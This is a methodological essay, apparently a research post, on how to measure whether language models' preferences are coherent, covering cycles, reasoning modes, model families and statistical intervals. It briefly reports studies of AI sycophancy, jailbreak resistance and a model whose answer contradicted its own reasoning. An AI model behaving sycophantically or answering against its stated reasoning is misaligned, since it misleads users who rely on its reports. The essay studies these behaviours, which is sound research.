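Developers can also train for consistency directly. In an early example, *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) took people's judgements about which of two summaries was better and flipped 10% of them to simulate mistakes. They then ranked the summaries by wins minus losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and generated a new set of comparisons that all agreed with the ranking. They called this method REPAIR and used it to train Llama 3 8B Instruct.

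The transitivity score is the share of sets of five summaries in which the model's choices form no cycle. Order consistency is the share of pairs in which the model makes the same choice after the summaries swap places. Negation consistency is the share of pairs in which the model reverses its answer when asked for the opposite relation.

| Training data | Transitivity | Order consistency | Negation consistency | Agreement with people |
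|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Comparisons with 10% flipped | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| Repaired comparisons | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 70.1% |
| Repaired comparisons plus negated questions | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% | 69.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on comparisons at all, even contradictory ones. Training on the noisy data accounted for 10.8 of the 14.3 points gained in transitivity and 18.2 of the 21 gained in order consistency. The rest may not be due only to the repaired data being more consistent, because the repaired set also had about twice as many comparisons.

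This suggests another reason for newer models to have fewer cycles. If developers train them on more pairwise judgements, they may become better at forced choices without becoming more coherent in other ways. The results for negation support this concern, since training on consistent rankings didn't help until the training data included negated questions. But the experiment only covered the quality of summaries and didn't test whether the gains carried over to choices between outcomes such as a kayak and a fall in poverty.

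Researchers have since trained models for other kinds of consistency. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a prompt surrounded by misleading or manipulative text as they would to the prompt alone. The training target is the model's own response to the clean prompt, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

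A similar method might make preferences more stable across wordings, but it wouldn't remove cycles by itself. If a model given clean prompts picked the apartment over the horse, the horse over the kayak and the kayak over the apartment, training it to give the same answers on other prompts would preserve the cycle.

*Incoherent Values?* proposes using its ladders as a reward in training. A developer who did this would need a different test to check the result, because a model could learn to pass the ladder test without becoming more coherent elsewhere.

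### A fair comparison

Researchers should score the base and instruction-tuned models the same way, preferably by log-probability. They should also report how much of the total probability goes to "A" and "B". If that share is tiny for one model, its score is weak evidence of its preferences. The letters that the models output at temperature 0 can serve as a second measure if researchers collect them from both models.

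Both models should also get the same plain-text prompt, with the same worked examples, half answered "A" and half "B". An instruction-tuned model normally receives questions in a chat format, which may bring out the assistant persona more strongly, so its results in that format should go in a separate column. Reporting results separately for each order of the options would show whether the base model is just picking the first one. Questions with known answers would show whether each model understands the options.

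When measuring cycles and decisiveness, researchers should then match the models' output entropy by adjusting the temperature, and report the scores before and after matching. If they have log-probabilities, they can calculate the effect of the adjustment without asking the models more questions. They should run the same check on utility-model fit if they use single sampled answers.

Strict monotonicity doesn't need matching if they score each order separately, because changing a positive temperature never alters which of two probabilities is higher. A series that rises at one positive temperature therefore rises at all of them. Averaging the two orders removes this guarantee, because the temperature can change the size of a rise in one order relative to a fall in the other.

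Researchers would still need a rule for tiny drops. For each model, they could measure how much the logit gap typically changes when they paraphrase the same question, and ignore any drop smaller than that. In the invented example, the fall from 0.72 to 0.71 would probably be ignored, but a fall from 0.72 to 0.40 would still count. They should choose the rule before seeing the results, because a rule that ignores too many drops could make almost any model look coherent.

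A single pair of models can't show whether a difference is typical, so the comparison needs several model families. Including the intermediate training stages would also make it more informative. The Allen Institute has released the OLMo 2 base model and the versions after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage. Running the same cycle, lottery and ladder tests on each would show at which stage coherence changes, and whether it changes by more than the fall in entropy predicts.

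## Comparing the same model with and without reasoning

A base model and its instruction-tuned version have different parameters, so comparing them shows the combined effect of all the extra training. Models with a reasoning switch allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can ask the same network the same questions with reasoning on and off. With size, pretraining and post-training fixed, any difference in coherence must come from the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or from something else the researcher changed along with the switch.

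The comparison also tests the claim that coherence rises with capability, because turning reasoning on often raises exam scores without changing the network. But the comparison doesn't show what the model would be like if its developer had never trained it to reason, since that training affects both modes. With proprietary models, researchers also have to trust that both modes use the same network.

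### Six pairs from the ladder study

*Incoherent Values?* tested whether models choose an outcome more often as it improves, and it includes six of these pairs. Each cell shows the score with reasoning off, then on.

| Model | Strict monotonicity | Change in points | Series with a significant upward trend | Within-ladder accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | +32.9 | 86.1% → 76.8% | 95.8% → 98.5% |
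| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | +20.2 | 82.3% → 70.0% | 98.4% → 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | +17.3 | 77.2% → 66.3% | 99.0% → 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | +4.1 | 63.5% → 58.0% | 98.8% → 98.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | +2.1 | 89.6% → 74.3% | 97.7% → 94.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | −8.8 | 79.1% → 75.8% | 98.6% → 97.5% |

Strict monotonicity rose in five of the six pairs, but the share of series with a significant upward trend fell in all six. Ajayi and colleagues mention this fall only for the three GPT-5.4 models.

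Flat series could explain both changes, because they pass the strict test and fail the trend test. If reasoning makes a model more certain that medical treatments matter more than tax policy, the model may pick all seven versions of a treatment over a tax cut, whereas before it picked only the better ones.

For GPT-5.4 Nano, flat series can't explain the whole gain. With reasoning on, 58.2% of its series passed the strict test and 76.8% had a significant upward trend. These add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the series did both. With reasoning off, at most 25.3% did both. The published percentages aren't enough to determine whether flat series could explain the whole gain for the other five models.

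Held-out choices were also easier to predict with reasoning on, and the AUC rose in all six pairs. Part of the increase came from the fixed statements. For Nemotron, the AUC rose from 89.1% to 95.3%, but it also rose from 52.6% to 65.6% when the researchers shuffled the places on the ladder. The real places therefore added 37 points without reasoning and 30 with it. With reasoning, they also added slightly less for GPT-5.4 Mini and slightly more for the other four models.

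### Does reasoning matter more than scale?

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning seems more important than scale, because Nano with reasoning scored higher than both Mini and the full GPT-5.4 without it. Within this family, reasoning added 17 to 33 points. Going from Nano to the full model added 16 points without reasoning and 0.4 with it. But going from Nano to Mini without reasoning added 29 points, more than reasoning added to either of the two larger models.

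The other three pairs give the claim little support. Reasoning lowered their scores by an average of 0.9 points, whereas it raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores by an average of 23.5. These three pairs can't test the effect of scale, because each uses a model from a different developer, in only one size. With reasoning off, the six models' scores ranged from 25% to 80%, so the choice of model made a bigger difference than turning reasoning on did. The data support the narrower claim that reasoning raised strict monotonicity in GPT-5.4 models by more than going from the smallest to the largest did.

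The researchers also argue that reasoning brings out structure a model already has and doesn't create any. If reasoning created coherence, they say, it should help most where coherence is lowest, but it helped least on the subjects where models were least coherent. The full GPT-5.4 rose from 56% to 90% on life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. However, there is only one ladder about religion, so that rise is a single extra series out of 30. Across the six models, lower starting coherence roughly went with larger gains, and Nano started lowest and gained most. This could partly be a ceiling effect, because Nano had 75 points left to gain and GLM-4.5 had about 20.

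### What else changed with the switch

The prompt also differed between the two conditions. With reasoning off, the model was told to answer with only "A" or "B". With reasoning on, it was told to take its time, reason through the question and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". Some of the effect could therefore come from the instruction. Researchers could separate the two by testing both prompts with reasoning on and off. If the longer prompt raised coherence even with reasoning off, ordinary step-by-step writing would be enough to produce a gain.

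The low output limits for the GPT-5.4 models are a bigger problem, because the three largest gains came from these models. A model probably runs out of tokens more often on hard comparisons, so excluding unfinished replies would leave a larger share of easy ones. If a version had no usable replies, its series could have fewer than seven win rates, and so fewer points at which the win rate could fall.

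Missing replies would also make a significant trend harder to detect, which could help explain the falls in the GPT-5.4 models. The researchers don't say how they scored incomplete series. Until someone repeats the test with a higher limit, the GPT-5.4 gains are less certain than their size suggests.

### Reasoning and choices between gambles

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rational preferences. Their tests included small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. To satisfy completeness, a model had to make the same choice after the options swapped places. To satisfy transitivity, it had to avoid cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

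For continuity, the model chose between a certain $20 and a lottery that paid $30 with probability $p$ and $10 otherwise. As $p$ rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points, the model should have switched to the lottery once and stayed with it. For independence, its choice between two options had to stay the same after the researchers mixed both with the same third option. For example, a model that prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20 if both pay $10 otherwise.

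Models that reasoned met the conditions more often. But in the continuity and independence tests, the prompt told the model to maximise its monetary gain. With that goal, the lottery is worth $20 when $p$ is 50%, since

$$0.5\times30+0.5\times10=20,$$

so a model can pass by doing the arithmetic. This shows that reasoning helps a model carry out a stated goal, which is different from having coherent preferences of its own.

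A second experiment avoids this problem by not stating a goal. Tak and colleagues had models choose between a certain sum and a gamble, and varied which had the higher average payoff. With reasoning on, Qwen3 4B switched sharply to the gamble once its average payoff exceeded the certain sum. Models without reasoning often chose the gamble at about the same rate whatever it paid. This is better evidence that reasoning makes choices between sums of money more orderly. The improvement may not carry over to outcomes like the kayak and the fall in poverty, because they have no stated value to multiply by a probability.

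In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles and found a similar difference between reasoning and conversational models. The reasoning models were more decisive and almost unaffected by the order of the options. They also changed their choices less when the researchers described the same gambles as losses instead of gains.

The researchers then fitted a four-parameter model of risky choice to each language model and used it to predict held-out choices. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual choices. In the last column, the prompt listed past payoffs, and the language model had to estimate the probabilities from them.

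| Conversational version → reasoning version | Stated probabilities | Past payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B → its mathematics version | 0.64 → 1.00 | 0.46 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct → Thinking | 0.57 → 0.99 | 0.50 → 0.94 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct → Think | 0.73 → 1.00 | 0.44 → 1.00 |

These models were trained separately, so the table combines the effect of writing out reasoning with the effect of the training. Ge and colleagues suspect the difference arises mainly in supervised fine-tuning. Training for reasoning doesn't always help, since DeepSeek's reasoning model had a poor fit in Wang, Li and Chen's study.

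Reasoning can also make a model more decisive without making it more consistent. Buchanan and Foster asked four open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to reason step by step before choosing a portfolio. The models' answers generally varied less when a question was repeated, but their position bias grew stronger or reversed. In a test that presents each pair once in random order, this could produce more cycles.

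### How reasoning could raise coherence

Reasoning could make a model more coherent by leading it to apply one criterion throughout. If it writes each time that saving lives matters most, it will rank a treatment, a fall in poverty and a kayak in the same order in every pair. It could also calculate what a lottery is worth, as Qwen3 may have done in the tests with money, instead of guessing. Finally, it could identify small improvements, such as a treatment that stops a disease getting worse instead of easing its symptoms.

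The ladder study has some evidence on the third. Within-ladder accuracy rose with reasoning only in the three GPT-5.4 models, which also had the largest gains in strict monotonicity. Nano ordered 24 ladders perfectly without reasoning and 64 with it, so noticing more improvements could explain much of its gain.

This explanation is weaker for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, it made about 17 fewer mistakes in 4,200 direct comparisons but failed about 520 fewer of its 3,000 series. It recognised nearly all the improvements without reasoning, so reasoning probably helped it treat them more consistently when comparing them with something unrelated. Missing replies could also have contributed.

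### How reasoning could lower coherence

Reasoning could lower coherence if a model settles on a different criterion each time. Suppose a model ranks the apartment above the horse and the horse above the kayak when it thinks about money, and the reverse when it thinks about adventure. If it thinks about money in a share $q$ of its answers and always follows its reasoning, the cycle probability is

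$$q(1-q).$$

If the same model picks the higher-priced option 80% of the time without reasoning, its cycle probability is 16%. With reasoning, this falls to 9% if the reasoning is about money in 90% of answers, but rises to 24% if the reasoning is about money in only 60%.

This could happen only if the written reasoning affects the choice. It did in *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning. Models changed 80.7% to 92.3% of their choices when researchers replaced the models' reasoning with an argument for the opposite action, and 1.3% to 9.3% when the replacement supported the same action.

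A change of rationale doesn't always change the choice, though. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 scenarios with reasoning on and off. Reasoning changed a model's verdict less often than it changed the ethical theory the model named. It also made judgements about people from different demographic groups more consistent in three of the five models, and less consistent in none. Varying rationales therefore lower coherence only if they favour different options.

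A model's answer can also differ from the conclusion of its written reasoning. Tak and colleagues give an example in which Qwen3 8B chose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that an AI can't receive money and concluded that "Indifferent" was correct, but then answered $30.

Reasoning may also make choices depend more on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 4B to act afraid with reasoning on, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble's average payoff was about 15% higher than the certain sum. Its score on the four conditions fell only modestly, so its preferences were nearly as coherent as before, though very different. The researchers report that such instructions often had little real effect on choices when reasoning was off.

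Even with a neutral prompt, a model may rank outcomes differently with and without reasoning. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models that reasoned before deciding chose to save a group over an individual more often than models that explained their choice afterwards. Reasoning can also change how a model interprets the description of an outcome. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all" and "or" to mean "one but not both". In most of the models, reasoning made at least one of these readings less common. Comparing only coherence scores would miss both kinds of change, so the utilities from the two modes are worth correlating as well.

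### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test the first explanation by writing a criterion into the prompt and leaving reasoning off. If coherence rose as much as it does with reasoning, a fixed criterion would be enough to produce the gain. For lotteries, they could put the expected payoff in the prompt.

To detect switching between criteria, researchers would have to repeat the whole reasoning at a temperature above 0 and record the main reason the model gives each time. If choices with the same stated reason were coherent, but choices with different stated reasons formed cycles when combined, switching would be the likely cause. Researchers could check this without relying on stated reasons by using Chawla and colleagues' method to estimate how many rankings the same model uses with and without reasoning. The ladder study ran its models at temperature 0, so it can't show this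 switching well.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues' medical study suggests that reasoning can help and hurt coherence at the same time. GPT-5's decisions fitted expected utility less often with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning, but they all fitted when the prompt included the model's own estimate of the probability of disease. One interpretation is that when GPT-5 reasoned at length, it applied its decision rule precisely but arrived at a different probability each time it had to estimate one.

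Reasoning may also leave a model's choices no more coherent, because the model can overlook the same flaw with or without it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much models rely on different sources, and ran four of the models with reasoning both on and off. Sources with impossible statistics influenced every model about as much as sources with valid ones, and reasoning didn't help.

### The effect of reasoning length

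Models vary widely in how much they reason when reasoning is turned on. In Madur's study, the average ranged from 33 tokens per question for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The ladder study doesn't give lengths, but its costs are a rough guide to them. Turning reasoning on made the test about 3 times as expensive for Nemotron, 7 times for Opus and 35 times for GLM-4.5. GLM-4.5 was also the only model to become less monotonic. This fits the idea that long reasoning lowers coherence, but one model is very weak evidence.

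Ge and colleagues varied the length of the explanation they asked models for. Most models made choices closer to maximising the average payoff when they gave a one-sentence explanation than when they gave none. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved choices back away from this, mainly in conversational models. The researchers didn't control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, and an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced it.

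Hägele and colleagues report that models' errors on tasks become less systematic as they reason for longer, but a model can make erratic errors on a task and still rank outcomes consistently. A direct test would vary the reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model may use before it has to answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* did this for questions about word meaning, using budgets that ranged from no reasoning to a limit of 8,192 tokens. It measured the budget $B$ as

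$$x=\log_2(B+1),$$

so no reasoning counts as 0 and each doubling of a large budget adds about 1.

The same design would work for preferences if researchers kept the prompt fixed and made the model answer when its budget ran out, so that no replies were missing. If reasoning helps mainly with arithmetic or with noticing improvements, coherence should rise over the first few hundred tokens and then level off. If longer reasoning leads the model to consider more competing criteria, coherence should fall again at the largest budgets.

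## Estimating a trend across models

Switching reasoning on or off, or changing its budget, shows the effect on one model. The claim that coherence rises with capability is about models in general, so the evidence for it is a correlation across the models in a study, with one data point per model. Mazeika and colleagues collected about 179,000 answers from each model, but extra answers only make each point more precise without adding new ones.

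*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for analysing one model's answers as though they came from independent participants. Once researchers average each model's answers into a single score, the model is the unit of analysis. *AI Revealed Preferences* therefore has 20 observations for estimating its trend, one per model, however many questions each model answered.

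### How little 20 models establish

The usual confidence interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ independent models uses a method of the statistician Ronald Fisher. It first converts $r$ to

$$z=\frac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

then adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converts the two limits back.

On the Quora questions, the Intelligence Index had a correlation of −0.67 with the logarithm of cycle probability, which gives a $z$ of −0.81. With 20 models, the margin on $z$ is 0.48, so the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.86 to −0.32. Squaring these limits shows that the index could account for between 10% and 74% of the variation between models.

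This assumes that the 20 models are independent, but they come from ten providers, and Anthropic and OpenAI supplied four each. If each provider counted as one observation, the interval would run from about −0.91 to −0.07. Cycles would still be likely to fall, but the trend could be anywhere from negligible to very strong.

The table repeats both calculations for other published correlations. The rows on hypothetical outcomes are from Mazeika and colleagues, and the rest are from *AI Revealed Preferences*.

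| Measure compared with capability | Correlation | Interval, counting models | Interval, counting developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical outcomes: cycles | −0.787 | −0.91 to −0.55 | −0.97 to −0.08 |
| Hypothetical outcomes: utility-model fit | 0.756 | 0.50 to 0.89 | 0.01 to 0.96 |
| Hypothetical outcomes: error on implicit lotteries | −0.676 | −0.85 to −0.37 | −0.95 to 0.16 |
| Hypothetical outcomes: error in valuing means to an end | −0.556 | −0.79 to −0.19 | −0.92 to 0.34 |
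| Quora: cycles | −0.67 | −0.86 to −0.32 | −0.91 to −0.07 |
| Quora: preference strength | 0.51 | 0.09 to 0.78 | −0.18 to 0.86 |
| GDPval: preference strength | 0.55 | 0.14 to 0.80 | −0.12 to 0.88 |
| Quora: cycles, without strongly biased models | −0.60 | −0.86 to −0.10 | −0.90 to 0.11 |
| GDPval: cycles, without strongly biased models | −0.25 | −0.70 to 0.35 | −0.81 to 0.55 |

These intervals for Mazeika and colleagues' results assume 23 models from seven developers, though neither number is certain from the paper. Without the OLMo models, there would be six developers and the interval for cycles would include zero.

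When all models are included, only the last row's interval includes zero. That row has only 13 models, and the two filtered correlations differ by about one standard error, which is too little to show that removing biased models weakened the GDPval trend more than the Quora trend.

A study of only a few models can easily miss a real trend. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that a researcher needs about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and calls its null result from six models inconclusive. In simulations for *STAMP* (2026), a test with 27 models detected a rank correlation of 0.7 about 97% of the time, but one of 0.5 only 68% of the time.

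Small samples can also produce too many false positives. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, tests that cluster answers by model have a false-positive rate of 8% to 12%, instead of the nominal 5%, when there are only 11 to 20 models.

None of these calculations accounts for how researchers choose their models. In *BenchScope* (2026), the correlation between scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MuSR, was −0.64 among the 188 models with complete public scores, but about +0.5 across the full leaderboard of 4,576 models. Adjusting for model size didn't remove the difference, so the 188 models must have been unusual in some other way. A set of 20 well-known models could be unusual too.

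### Why related models count for less

Models from one developer often share training data, architecture and post-training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike when models had the same provider, the same base architecture or a similar size. Models that share mistakes may also share habits in forced choices.

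The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect estimates how much such similarity costs. If each provider supplies $m$ models, and two models from one provider have a correlation of $\rho$ in whatever capability doesn't explain, then $n$ models are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. *AI Revealed Preferences* has two models per provider on average. With $\rho=0.5$, its 20 models would be worth about 13, and the interval for Quora cycles would run from −0.89 to −0.20. With $\rho=1$, they would be worth ten.

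Ten is probably too pessimistic for estimating a trend. Kish's formula applies to averages, and grouping models by provider reduces the precision of a trend less when each provider's models span a wide range of capability. But counting each provider as independent ignores connections between them, such as overlapping training text or one company training a model on another's outputs.

Researchers can test for some of these connections. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares the parameters of two open models to test whether they were trained separately. It found that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. The method in *PhyloLM*, by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), needs only the models' outputs, so it can be used on proprietary models. They measured how similar the outputs of 156 models were and drew family trees that matched the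 known relationships well.

A trend can also look too flat when the models are related. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied how five Qwen and three Llama models give in when a user pushes back. The three Llama models derive from a common parent, so they may differ less than if Meta had trained each one separately.

### Measuring the trend within families

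Differences between developers can create a trend that no developer's own models show. Suppose one company's models score 10, 20 and 30 on a capability index, and each has a cycle probability of 20%. Another company's models score 40, 50 and 60, and each has a cycle probability of 5%. Across all six models, the correlation between capability and cycle probability is −0.88, yet neither company's models became more coherent as they became more capable. The second company's models may have fewer cycles because it trains them on more pairwise choices.

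Pooling can also hide a relationship. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026), a study of language understanding in African languages, found a correlation of −0.01 between two measurements when it pooled the languages and −0.13 once it controlled for language. Pooling had the opposite effect on another pair of measurements, whose correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.06 with the same control.

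Pooling is more reasonable if developers differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found this pattern in about 100 public models. Model families differed in how much capability they got from a given amount of computation, but the relationship between capability and performance on more complex tasks was similar across families. Nobody has shown that the relationship between capability and preference coherence is also similar across families.

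The simplest remedy is to estimate a separate slope for each family. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human behaviour, shows why one family isn't enough. Llama 3.1's score rose 17 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters and another 12 between 70 and 405 billion. Gemma 3's score rose about 20 points between 4 and 12 billion, but its 12- and 27-billion models scored almost the same, so testing only those two would have shown no effect of size.

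A significant difference between two sizes shows only that those two networks differ. Each is a single training run, and another run at the same size might score differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained networks from different random starting points and found that on some tasks their scores formed two separate clusters. The dip from GPT-5.4 Mini to the full GPT-5.4 in *Incoherent Values?* could reflect this kind of chance variation as well as a difference in training recipe.

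A mixed-effects model combines the families without treating all models as unrelated. For model $i$ in family $f$, a researcher could fit

$$y_{fi}=a+b_W(c_{fi}-\bar c_f)+b_B\bar c_f+g\,r_{fi}+u_f+e_{fi}.$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of cycle probability, $c$ is capability, and $\bar c_f$ is the family's average capability. The indicator $r$ is 1 if the model reasons and 0 otherwise, $u_f$ is an offset for the family, and $e$ is the remaining variation. The coefficient $b_W$ is the trend within families, and $b_B$ is the trend across family averages. In the example with two companies, $b_W$ would be zero and $b_B$ would account for the whole trend. If slopes differ between families, the regression should also include a random slope for each family.

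Researchers can treat the family offsets as draws from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates for poorly measured families towards the average. *DEPART* (2026) did this for the interactions in a study of seven models, 54 languages and about 18 benchmarks, because hundreds of separate coefficients would have fitted noise. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) used family offsets for benchmark scores.

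The method doesn't make up for missing families, though. *AMEL* (2026) used a mixed-effects model to study how earlier messages sway the judgements of 12 language models from five providers, and it limits its result to the families it tested.

*AI Revealed Preferences* could support only a weak version of this analysis. Five of its ten providers have only one model, so they can't help estimate a slope within providers. DeepSeek has two, but V3 isn't a reasoning model and R1 is, so a slope between them would mix the effect of capability with the effect of reasoning.

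Leaving out one model family at a time is an easier check. *AI Revealed Preferences* did this for the growing preference for shorter versions of tedious tasks. The correlation fell furthest without Google's Gemini models, to 0.49 (p = 0.05). The study doesn't report the same check for cycles.

Researchers can also test a trend by shuffling the scores within each family, as *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) did. If the trend is stronger in the real data than in nearly all the shuffled versions, differences between families can't explain it. Shuffling scores within each provider in *AI Revealed Preferences* would give 13,824 possible arrangements, enough for a test, but one with low power.

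### Capability and reasoning rise together

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the nine models that always reason average 39.7 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 25.8 for the nine that never reason. The other two, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, decide when to reason and score 47 and 57.

If we count those two as reasoning models, the correlation between reasoning and the index is 0.55. Suppose reasoning cut every model's cycle probability by the same factor and capability had no effect of its own. The correlation between capability and the logarithm of cycle probability would then be −0.55. That is well inside the interval around the published −0.67, so we can't conclude from the overall correlation that capability matters apart from reasoning.

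Position bias shows the problem more clearly because the study reports it for each model. On Quora questions, the average bias was 94 Elo points for reasoning models and 230 for the others. On GDPval assignments, the averages were 101 and 417. A smaller bias would lower the cycle count.

| Correlation between capability and size of position bias | Quora | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 models | −0.44 | −0.48 |
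| After adjusting for reasoning | −0.19 | −0.22 |

Each correlation shrinks by more than half when models are compared only with others of the same reasoning type. The remaining correlations are small, and with 20 models, zero is well inside their intervals. Reasoning could therefore explain much of the link between capability and position bias, and some of the trend in cycles.

The study reports separate correlations for reasoning and non-reasoning models only for the tedious tasks. The correlation is 0.83 (interval 0.37 to 0.96) for the nine models that always reason and 0.58 (interval −0.14 to 0.90) for the nine that never do. These intervals are too wide to show whether the trend differs between the groups. The researchers have released the models' responses, so someone could calculate separate correlations for cycles too, but nine models per group would be too few for a precise answer.

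Adjusting for other variables makes the estimate for capability less precise, especially when they are closely related to capability. Including reasoning in a regression would widen the interval for capability by about 20%, because the two are correlated. Release date has a rank correlation of at least 0.75 with the capability index in this sample, so including it would widen the interval by about 50% or more.

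*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) averaged its 14 models by family, which left only seven observations. It found a rank correlation of 0.89 between two aspects of debate (p = 0.012). Leaving out any one family never lowered the correlation below 0.83. Adjusting for the models' initial accuracy lowered it to 0.77 and raised the p-value to 0.088. The study treats the adjusted figure as a sensitivity check, not a separate confirmation, which seems right for so few observations.

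### Choosing the scales

Switching to another capability index rarely changes much, because benchmarks are usually about as correlated with each other as the indices in *AI Revealed Preferences* are. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), 127 of 132 benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.85 with at least one other benchmark, though some of these correlations are based on only five models.

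Measuring capability with an exam such as MMLU can also distort the trend, because strong models score near the maximum, and their coherence may keep improving while their scores barely change. A composite index helps, as long as its scores come from the same reasoning mode as the preference test. For models with optional reasoning, *AI Revealed Preferences* used index scores with reasoning on. If GPT-5.4 answered many of the Quora choices without reasoning, its score of 57 would overstate its capability in that experiment.

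A logarithmic scale is reasonable for cycle rates if the rate tends to fall by a constant factor with each equal increase in capability. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, and the value a researcher substitutes for a model with no cycles can move its point a long way. In a test with 2,400 sets of three, adding half a cycle gives a rate of 0.02%, while adding a whole one gives 0.04%. Fitting the counts of cycles directly avoids this choice.

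Some scores can make steady progress look sudden. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from metrics with thresholds. A model's probability of reasoning correctly might rise smoothly with size, while its score on a test that marks each answer right or wrong stays flat and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues used continuous scores instead, most of the curves were smooth.

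Under strict monotonicity, an even rise in the chance of passing each step produces an uneven rise in the pass rate, because a series passes only if the win rate doesn't fall at any of six steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the pass rate is $p^6$. As $p$ rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the pass rate goes from 5% to 12%, 26% and 53%. Counting cycles among majority choices also involves a threshold, at 50%. A model that picks the kayak over the apartment 52% of the time and one that does so 48% of the time have opposite majority choices, and that small difference can remove a cycle.

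Some jumps are not caused by the choice of metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) repeated its tests with continuous scores and still found that performance improved abruptly once a model became good enough at predicting text. The clusters in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* also remained when the score was continuous. Researchers who see a jump in coherence should therefore also plot the underlying choice probabilities and, if they can, train or test more than one model on each side of the jump.

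### Items and multiple outcomes

The questions are also a sample, and a different set might rank the models differently. In the Quora test, models compared only questions with the same number, so the test consists of 20 separate groups of ten questions. To estimate the sampling error, researchers should resample these groups rather than the 2,400 overlapping sets of three questions.

This kind of resampling can produce narrow intervals that are easy to misread. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) resampled test questions 2,000 times for 20 trained variants of a model, and warns that the resulting intervals apply only to those variants. An interval for models in general also requires resampling model families. Even that leaves out some uncertainty, because measurements vary with the random training seed as well as with the prompts (*Measured or Real?*,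 2026).

Noise in the coherence scores usually weakens a correlation. If 70% of the variation in measured coherence were real and the rest were random error, a true correlation of −0.80 would appear as −0.67. Asking every model the same questions reduces the noise in comparisons between them, because an unusually hard question then affects all the models.

Testing many outcomes creates the opposite risk, which is finding trends by chance. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports 90 correlations between 15 outcomes and six alternative indices. Even if none of the trends were real, we would expect four or five of these correlations to have p-values below 0.05. Their signs are consistent, so chance is unlikely to explain all the results, but the correlations overlap too much to count as 90 independent tests. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that language models make this problem worse, because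 researchers can easily try many prompts, settings and ways of reading the answers.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $j$th with $0.05\,j/k$. For four outcomes with p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three count as discoveries. *Incoherent Values?* used this procedure to decide which of a model's 100 ladders had a real effect on its choices. That use of the procedure doesn't correct for comparing several coherence scores across models.

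### A design that could settle the question

A better study would test size, post-training, reasoning and capability separately, using the same items throughout. It could include:

- 36 instruction-tuned open models from 12 developers, with three sizes per developer, each about four times larger than the last, and reasoning off;
- the base version of each of these models;
- 12 models with a reasoning switch, each from a different developer, tested in both modes with the same prompt;
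- 20 proprietary models, to extend the range of capability.

Finding 12 suitable families would probably mean including some older models and accepting uneven gaps between sizes. The researchers should also check whether a developer built two families from the same parent model, and count them as one if so. Cost is less of an obstacle, since the model calls for *AI Revealed Preferences* cost around $800 in total.

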